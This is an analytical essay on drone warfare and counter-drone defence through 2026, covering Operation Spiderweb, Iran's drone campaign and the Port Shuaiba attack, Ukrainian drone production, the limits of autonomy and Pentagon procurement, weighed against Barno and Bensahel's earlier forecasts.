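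Grieco and Bremer argued in *Contesting the Air Littoral* that the Air Force was too preoccupied with defence. To the extent that it considered the air littoral, it focused on shooting drones down, although filling the low sky with drones is easier and cheaper than clearing it. Grieco and Bremer wanted the United States to fill it. In a war over Taiwan, successive waves of cheap drones could find and attack a Chinese invasion fleet even if neither side controlled the air above. They cited a study which found that modern amphibious operations without air superiority had succeeded only 14 per cent of the time. The idea suits a country that mainly wants to stop others from seizing territory. It helps less with protecting American soldiers at a base within range of enemy drones, because they still need a way to shoot those drones down.

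### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine showed how exposed air bases had become. In Operation Spiderweb its security service hid 117 small drones in the roofs of wooden cabins and used lorries to bring them close to airfields deep inside Russia. The roofs opened by remote control, and pilots used mobile phone networks to steer the drones into bombers parked in the open. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and around ten of those were destroyed.

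The 2018 list came close to foreseeing this. Its entry on air bases was about those near the fighting, and it raised the idea of concealed launchers only under supply lines, where Barno and Bensahel mentioned missiles hidden in shipping containers on merchant ships. Spiderweb reached bases that had relied on distance for safety, and destroyed bombers of types that Russia no longer builds. Most American bombers also stand in the open, at a handful of bases. But the operation took about 18 months of secret preparation and did not put the Russian bomber force out of action. Russian bombers were firing cruise missiles at Ukraine again within a week.

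### American defences before the war with Iran

In *Countering the Swarm*, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025) examined for CNAS how well American forces overseas could cope with drone attacks. From their analysis of defence spending, they concluded that the Pentagon had been investing in counter-drone equipment for nearly a decade, but on too small a scale and with too little urgency.

To stop a drone, defenders have to detect it, track it, decide whether it is hostile, choose a weapon, fire and check the result, usually within minutes. Detection is often the hardest part. Most air defence radars are designed to detect fast jets at high altitude, and a small drone is slow, low and easy to lose among other echoes. Cameras and microphones reveal less about the defender's position than radar does, but they usually locate the drone less accurately. Because no single sensor or weapon works against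 every drone, Pettyjohn and Campbell recommended several layers of defence, with hardening and concealment in case they all fail. They also wanted every unit to be able to defend itself and tests to be more realistic, since prototypes often faced poor imitations of enemy drones.

American crews had done better in action than readers of the 2024 column might expect. From October 2023, Iranian-backed militias repeatedly attacked US bases in Iraq and Syria, usually with one or two drones or missiles at a time, and the defenders stopped most of them. Over time, though, the attacks caused injuries, reduced readiness and used up interceptors that the Pentagon had to replace.

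Pettyjohn and Campbell also ran a tabletop exercise, a discussion-based war game, on how China might use drones in a war over Taiwan. They concluded that China would probably send large mixed salvos of drones and missiles as well as autonomous swarms, and that the United States could lose without much larger stocks of better defences. They considered high-power microwaves, which disable electronics and use no interceptors, the most promising defence against swarms. Such an exercise cannot show how likely defeat is, because its organisers and players have to assume how well each weapon works. But it did expose a weakness in the American plan to spread forces across many sites, since all of them would need protection from drones.

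### Iranian drone attacks in 2026

The war with Iran tested these defences on a much larger scale. According to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Drone Strategy (Part 1)*, Iran and its allies launched about 4,400 one-way attack drones between 28 February and the ceasefire of 7 April, and defenders intercepted about 90 per cent, which would mean some 440 got through. These figures do not give a rate for American bases, because they cover every kind of target in several countries, including airports and oil facilities, and half of the drones went to the United Arab Emirates. *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives interception rates of 80 to 90 per cent for some Gulf states. The governments supplied those rates, but the rates match the best that Ukraine has achieved.

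The Gulf states shot down drones with helicopters, aeroplanes and short-range ground weapons. American forces had two interceptor drones, the Coyote and the Roadrunner, and a guided rocket called APKWS. In 2023 Barno and Bensahel called jet fighters "entirely ill-suited" to fighting drones. That was too sweeping for drones the size of a Shahed, since American F-15Es helped to stop an Iranian attack on Israel in April 2024.

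Bombing also reduced the number of drones defenders faced. In March the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Dan Caine, said Iranian drone launches had fallen by 83 per cent since the start of the war, according to WTOP (2026). American and Israeli aircraft were hitting launchers, storage sites and factories, although CSIS notes that Iran may also have been rationing its remaining drones. But Iran hid its drones in tunnels and among civilian buildings, and kept launching them. The Washington Institute counts 20 to 50 launches a day in early April and about 137 on the day of the ceasefire.

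On the war's second day, a drone killed six American reservists and wounded 35 people at Port Shuaiba, a commercial harbour in Kuwait. It was the deadliest attack on American troops in the conflict. The soldiers had been in bunkers since seven that morning, according to the Associated Press' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). At about 9:38 a loudspeaker gave the all-clear, and they took off their helmets. About twenty minutes later the drone came through the roof of their command post. Radar had not detected it, and no alarm had sounded. An official said in ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026) that investigators had identified it as a jet-powered Shahed.

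The Army's review concluded that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties, citing bunkers, blast walls, an alarm and layered defences at all US bases in Kuwait. AsiaOne's *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* (2026) describes sworn statements in which many of the soldiers disagreed. Several had tried to get a counter-drone system, and one recalled being told it was "not a priority" for the port. Another unit had asked for overhead cover for the tin-roofed command post, but the Army gave priority to another site. The night before the attack, quadcopters hovered over the port, and the soldiers had no way to shoot them down. The nearest American air defence was a Patriot missile battery more than 16 kilometres away and poorly suited to drones.

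A counter-drone system might have missed the Shahed, as the radar did, but overhead cover protects people even when no one detects the drone. Commanders had moved the soldiers from Camp Arifjan, a large base, to spread out forces that Iran might attack. Dispersal makes sense against missiles, but here it left the soldiers with weaker protection. Pettyjohn and Campbell had feared a similar problem in the Pacific.

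Iran also attacked air bases. An analyst quoted in The i Paper's *Trump is hailing his military success* (2026) saw a deliberate pattern of attacks on radars, communications, aircraft and base infrastructure. American forces still continued to strike 300 to 500 targets a day, by CSIS's count. The assumption that the Air Force could fight from contested bases therefore held against Iran, whose launchers were under heavy attack. China could fire far more missiles, and its launchers would be much harder for the United States to bomb.

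### Interceptors and the state of defences in late 2026

Defenders often spend far more than attackers. Grieco and Bremer describe US warships firing $2.1 million missiles at Houthi drones that cost as little as a few thousand dollars. Stopping the April 2024 attack on Israel reportedly cost at least ten times what Iran spent on it. These comparisons leave out the value of the ship or barracks that the interceptor saves, which may justify the price. Supply is a harder limit than money, because factories cannot replace the most advanced interceptors quickly.

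Cheaper weapons ease the problem. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million, a Coyote about $100,000 and an APKWS rocket about $30,000. Fox News reports that the United States has also sent its forces in the Middle East the Merops, an interceptor drone that costs about $15,000. American and Gulf forces generally saved their Patriots for use against missiles, according to CSIS, but by March they had still used hundreds and perhaps thousands across the region.

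The attacking drones are becoming more expensive too. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, told Congress in May that the days of $35,000 Iranian drones were over, according to *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026). The new ones had jet engines, better sensors and electronic warfare equipment. It is easier to justify using an expensive interceptor against a more expensive drone, but jet-powered drones leave defenders less time to react.

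Attacks continued after the ceasefire. On 5 June US forces shot down four one-way drones heading for the Strait of Hormuz, according to CENTCOM (2026), the American command for the region. In late July an unnamed US official told The Intercept (2026) that several bases had suffered "significant" damage. The official said stocks of advanced interceptors such as the Patriot were so low that American forces were no longer shooting down every Iranian missile and drone. One anonymous official is thin evidence for so serious a claim, though the claim fits the heavy use of Patriots in March.

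By the end of 2026 the United States had better counter-drone weapons than when Barno and Bensahel wrote about Tower 22, and far more practice in using them. It still did not have enough to protect every exposed unit. Port Shuaiba, about 100 kilometres from Iran, had none when it was attacked. The Army's review of that attack is nearly 400 pages long, with many pages blacked out, and according to the Associated Press it contains little about how to prevent another.

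## Cheap mass, autonomy and the record in Ukraine

The shortage of interceptors in 2026 was a problem of numbers, and Barno and Bensahel had been predicting since 2018 that numbers would matter again. In June 2018, *War in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Barno and Bensahel, 2018) applied to warfare the idea of Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, that advances in artificial intelligence, robotics and biotechnology were combining into a new industrial revolution.

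Barno and Bensahel thought artificial intelligence might speed up combat so much that responding effectively would mean "taking humans out of the decision cycle". Letting machines decide to kill people was "fraught with moral peril", they wrote, but an army might have to do it to survive, because its enemies would race to do the same. Their argument depends on machines deciding well as well as quickly. A fast system that bombs wrecks and decoys is no better than a slower human. They also did not say which decisions machines should take over first. Navies have let automatic guns shoot down incoming missiles for decades, and few people object, because there is no time to get a person's approval. Sending a machine to look for soldiers is much harder to justify.

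They also predicted the return of mass, meaning strength in numbers. They took the idea from T.X. Hammes, who argued that the US armed forces had traded mass for precision, fighting with small forces and guided weapons. Cheap manufacturing, especially 3D printing, would soon give many countries and groups large numbers of precise weapons. Barno and Bensahel wanted the United States to move from a few very expensive weapons to many cheap ones, above all swarms of autonomous drones. Hammes thought such swarms might make defence the dominant form of warfare, since denying an area to an enemy would be much easier than using it.

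### Swarms and the defender

Barno and Bensahel kept warning that American troops defending bases were in danger, even though those troops ought to benefit if swarms favour the defender. Hammes (2020), in *Key Technologies and the Revolution of Small, Smart, and Cheap*, largely explains why. An attacker has to move, and moving ships, aircraft and vehicles are easy to detect. A defender can hide launchers in a city or a forest, where they give off no signal until they fire. The United States usually fights far from home, so its ships, tanker aircraft and supply convoys must cross long distances in view of the enemy. Hammes concluded that intervening abroad would take far more lives and money than before.

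Distance is not the whole explanation, because the soldiers killed at Tower 22 and Port Shuaiba were not advancing. Hammes made an exception for major bases, which are too large and emit too many signals to hide. The advantage therefore goes to whoever is harder to find, often but not always the defender. A concealed Ukrainian drone team has the advantage over a Russian column, as does a concealed Iranian launcher over an American base. Barno and Bensahel never said this explicitly, but it makes their forecast consistent with their warnings.

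Hammes concluded that cheap weapons should help the United States, provided its allies have them in place before a war starts, because in Europe and Asia it mainly wants to stop Russia or China from seizing territory.

### Helicopters on a visible battlefield

Four months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Barno and Bensahel warned in *The Other Big Lessons That the U.S. Army Should Learn from Ukraine* (2022) that the Army might be unable to hide its forces. Phone videos, social media, commercial satellites and drones had revealed Russian positions to anyone with a laptop, and American armoured units were just as large and conspicuous. Barno and Bensahel expected artificial intelligence to increase the danger by detecting subtle patterns of movement. An enemy might then find it easier to destroy supply convoys than fighting units. People serving in the Army told them that exercises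 rarely simulated such dangers realistically because doing so was too disruptive.

Barno and Bensahel's most concrete advice was that expendable drones should take over scouting, surveillance and close air support, and perhaps carry supplies, in place of the Army's 3,500 or so helicopters. They wrote that Russia had reportedly lost more than 170 helicopters in four months, while the United States had lost fewer than 75 in combat during two decades in Iraq and Afghanistan. The figure for Russia was close to Ukraine's claims, and counts based on photographs were much lower, but even a third of it would be a far higher rate of loss than the American one. Missiles and guns brought down most of these helicopters, so drones mattered mainly as a cheaper replacement.

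The Army partly followed this course in February 2024, when it cancelled its reconnaissance helicopter. Its chief of staff, General Randy George, said the war in Ukraine had shown that "aerial reconnaissance has fundamentally changed", as Barno and Bensahel reported the following month. Sensors and weapons on drones and in space had become cheaper, more common and longer in range. The Army also decided to retire its ageing Shadow and Raven drones, which had become too easy to destroy. But it kept its programme for a new aircraft to transport troops, which cheap drones cannot do.

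### One F-35A or 15,300 drones

In the same 2024 column, Barno and Bensahel quoted Hammes's comparison of the F-35A fighter with the Sunflower, a Chinese one-way attack drone. Buying and operating one F-35A over its life costs at least $460 million, and a Sunflower costs about $30,000. The column equates one F-35A with 16,000 drones, but these costs give about 15,300. Hammes then doubled the number to 32,000 because only about half of F-35As are fully ready for every mission at any given time. Doubling the corrected number gives about 30,700.

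Hammes compared the jet's lifetime cost with the drone's purchase price, which matters more than the slip in the arithmetic. The jet's purchase price, about $130 million, would buy some 4,300 Sunflowers. Drones also need storage, maintenance, crews and new guidance equipment as jammers improve.

Unlike a Sunflower, an F-35A can attack more than once. If a Sunflower carries about 50 kilograms of explosive, as a Shahed does, 15,300 of them could deliver roughly 765 tonnes. An F-35A carrying two 900-kilogram bombs inside its fuselage would need about 425 flights to drop as much. If defenders shot down 90 per cent of the drones, as they did with Iran's in 2026, the jet would need only about 43 flights to match the drones that got through. The bombs cost extra, and the jet has to survive, but it can also attack moving targets and fight other aircraft.

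Range and launch also complicate the comparison. Both aircraft can hit targets about 1,000 kilometres away, but the F-35A can fly farther by refuelling from a tanker in flight. China could launch Sunflowers at Taiwan from its own territory, while the United States would first have to bring similar drones across the Pacific. Hammes wrote in 2020 that a standard 20-foot shipping container holds 18 Israeli Harpy attack drones. At that density, 15,300 drones would fill 850 containers, and people would have to move the containers, plan the routes and launch the drones. Iran and its allies launched only about 4,400 drones in their spring campaign.

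Hammes was asking which purchase "creates more problems for air defense". The ratio is useful for that question because defenders have to deal with every drone separately, and an attacker who loses a hundred of them has lost $3 million and no pilots. The comparison does not show that drones could do the F-35A's job.

### Production and casualties in Ukraine

Barno and Bensahel were right about mass. In early 2024 they were struck by President Volodymyr Zelensky's call for a million new drones that year. By July 2026 he was claiming an output of 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). The exact number is uncertain. A month earlier, *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help* (Korshak, 2026) gave a figure of four million. *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production*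 (Zakharchenko, 2026) put expected output for the year at six to seven million FPV drones alone.

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing orders, deliveries and production with one another, and small drones with large ones. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, described deliveries to the ministry's procurement agency rather than production. These deliveries had reached almost 3.7 times the previous year's level, a rise of about 270 per cent. In November Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reported that Ukraine had allocated about 30 billion euros for 9 million drones in 2026. That averages more than 3,000 euros each, several times the price of an FPV drone, so the total probably includes many larger aircraft.

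Estimates of the share of casualties caused by drones have risen too. In May 2025 Salinas and LeVay cited estimates of 60 to 70 per cent. In August an article in Foreign Affairs (2025) attributed 80 per cent of Russian casualties and 90 per cent of destroyed Russian armoured vehicles to Ukrainian drones. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reports that the former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov later credited drones with 95 per cent of battlefield strikes. A strike may miss or hit an empty vehicle, so that figure is not a share of casualties.

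Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ukraine’s drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (2026) that Ukrainian drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and 25 October 2026. Officials check video of each hit, but units have a reason to exaggerate because verified hits earn them points that they exchange for equipment. Combined with Zakharchenko's production estimate, the count implies one casualty for every 16 to 19 FPV drones built. This ratio is very rough, because other drones also cause casualties and many FPV drones attack vehicles or fail on the way, but it suggests why both armies need so many.

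### How much the software decides

Autonomy has advanced much less than production. In early 2024, CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* found that people piloted most drones on both sides, few drones shared a network, and true swarms were absent. Much of this still held in August 2026, when the Carnegie Endowment published *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* by Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer. Steckler wrote that the vast majority of unmanned systems in the war were far from autonomous and that all of them needed at least one pilot. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting.

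A single FPV strike typically takes three to six people, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. They include a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack.

Software now helps these crews navigate and hit the targets they have chosen. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module for $300 per drone. Steckler cites an earlier CSIS study which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An army could then get the same number of drones to their targets with about a fifth as many launches, although the strikes remained imprecise.

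Evidence of drones that choose their own targets is patchier. CSIS wrote in mid-2026 that nobody had fielded a drone that could carry out a whole mission alone, and that Russia's V2U had come closest, but the same paper later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. On 2 December 2026 Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones, and Kryzhanivska reports that some Russian designs can find, select and attack targets without an operator. It is unclear whether the drones that hit Kyiv chose their targets or only navigated there on their own. Nobody appears to have published a reliable figure for the share of targets that software selects, but the number of pilots in the war suggests the share is small.

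Petraeus and Flanagan (2026), in *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn’t ready for it*, expect this to change quickly. They predict that autonomous machines will form units as large as battalions and coordinate without people, and that the side that waits for human approval will lose. This is a stronger version of what Barno and Bensahel wrote in 2018, but it is still a forecast. In September Petraeus said both armies were racing to build swarms, according to Hauschild (2026), in *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus*. The head of The Fourth Law had called the state of swarming "overstated" in January. Zelensky has warned that artificial intelligence could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027, according to Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*.

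Barno and Bensahel expected the speed of combat to push armies towards autonomy, but in Ukraine the main pressure has been jamming. Fibre-optic cable also defeats jamming and keeps a human pilot in control, so autonomous targeting is not inevitable.

Speed has mattered more in headquarters. American staff used the Maven targeting system in the war with Iran. An intelligence official quoted by Steckler said that image-recognition software had raised the number of targets processed from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's language model Claude had raised it to 5,000. At that rate, one person working around the clock would have 17 seconds for each target. Many people share the work, and American forces struck only about 340 targets a day, but a human can clearly stay in the decision cycle and still have little time to think.

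CSIS wants the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons to cover such software as well as drones. Those rules require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but do not define "appropriate". In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update them within 90 days.

### A revolution or a static front

Salinas and LeVay call the spread of FPV drones a military revolution, meaning that armies have to reorganise around the new weapon. Spain did this in the sixteenth century when it combined early muskets with pikemen in a formation called the tercio. They propose giving every American infantry platoon a nine-person drone squad. Ukraine has reorganised to some extent by creating a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems.

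CNAS saw drones in Ukraine as an evolution in warfare, because they did work that aircraft, artillery and anti-tank missiles already did, but more cheaply and in greater numbers. Each army quickly copied the other's commercial technology, so neither gained a decisive advantage. CNAS judged that drones mattered more for finding artillery targets than for attacking. Later casualty figures have made that judgement out of date, although Ukraine turned to drones partly because it was short of conventional weapons and soldiers.

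Sceptics can also argue that Ukraine's front suits drones unusually well. An FPV crew works best from a prepared hiding place, a few kilometres from an enemy it has watched for weeks. A rapid advance would overrun crews or force them to keep moving. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops took more than 1,000 square kilometres of Russia's thinly defended Kursk region in about two weeks, although both armies had plenty of drones. The main front had largely stopped moving by the end of 2022, before FPV drones were common, so these drones did not create the stalemate.

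Poor manoeuvre also explains some of the losses. Neither army has regularly managed to coordinate tanks, artillery, engineers and aircraft in large attacks, and small groups crossing open ground without support are easy targets. The political scientist Stephen Biddle, whom CNAS cites among the sceptics, has long argued that armies survive modern firepower by dispersing, using cover and combining their weapons. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) goes further and argues that cultural bias has led Western countries to put too much faith in unmanned systems and too little in human mass.

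This argument is weakened by the fact that drones are one reason for the poor manoeuvre. Troops who gather for a large attack are quickly seen and hit, so commanders send them forward in small groups. By March 2025 Russia had also retaken most of the ground Ukraine had seized in Kursk, helped by fibre-optic drones that attacked lorries on the main supply road. An American army that moved quickly and controlled the air at higher altitudes would probably lose fewer soldiers to FPV drones than either side has in Ukraine. But its bases and depots, which Barno and Bensahel worried about most, would still be fixed targets.

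### American purchases of cheap drones

In March 2024 Barno and Bensahel doubted that Replicator, the Pentagon's main programme for cheap autonomous weapons, would succeed. It began in 2023 and aimed to field thousands of attritable systems (ones cheap enough to lose) within two years. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, according to Steckler. Most were Switchblades, small one-way attack drones that cost about $100,000 each, while comparable Ukrainian drones cost under $1,000. Two officials involved told Steckler that bureaucracy was largely to blame. Replicator had no budget of its own, a committee of the military services chose the drones, and separate offices managed the Switchblade's airframe and its warhead.

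Petraeus and Flanagan think Replicator also neglected how units would fight with the systems it bought. They warn of "autonomous trinkets instead of autonomous warfare", as quoted in Hvylya's *Pentagon's Replicator Program Promises Thousands of Autonomous Systems, Delivers Only Hundreds*.

The Pentagon has since become far more ambitious. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which replaced Replicator, started with $225 million in late 2025, and the Pentagon's 2027 budget request for it was about $54 billion. A separate $1.1 billion programme, Drone Dominance, is buying small attack drones. Zakharchenko reported in July that the Pentagon planned to order fewer than 200,000 of them by February 2027. Steckler estimates that Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, so that order would last it about three weeks. A Ukrainian company with a British partner won the programme's first competition, well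 ahead of American firms.

The best American result so far is LUCAS, a roughly $35,000 one-way attack drone copied from the Shahed. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and its drones were in combat against Iran less than a year later. Steckler cautions that outsiders don't know how many drones the company can build.

Steckler lists eight kinds of barriers to wider use: technical, cultural, bureaucratic, political, industrial, testing, integration and oversight. Some also appear in Barno and Bensahel's work on adaptation. In 2016, the year of their column on protection, the general who ran the Army's aviation centre rejected calls for more drones, saying, "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms." The Army tried for more than a decade to pair Shadow drones with Apache helicopters, but crews found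 the Shadow slow to launch and often left it behind.

Industrial limits may be the hardest barrier to remove. Ukraine and Russia rely on cheap Chinese parts, which American rules restrict in weapons. One Kyiv manufacturer pays its workers about $500 a month, a tenth of typical American wages. Training is also a problem, because the Army's new drone course lasts three weeks, while Ukrainian soldiers say an FPV pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective.

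Steckler wants to keep some barriers. The Pentagon cut the staff of its weapons testing office by nearly 74 per cent in 2025, and Steckler fears that soldiers will receive equipment that fails in combat or that they refuse to use. Ukraine can test a cheap drone at the front and discard it if it performs poorly, but a large autonomous aircraft needs more careful testing.

Steckler expects a major war to remove many of the political and bureaucratic obstacles, and military culture to follow. But a war would not quickly supply the batteries, motors and basic chips that the United States does not make. Barno and Bensahel put their hopes in armies that adapt quickly once the fighting starts, but much of the adaptation needed for cheap drones has to happen in factories beforehand.
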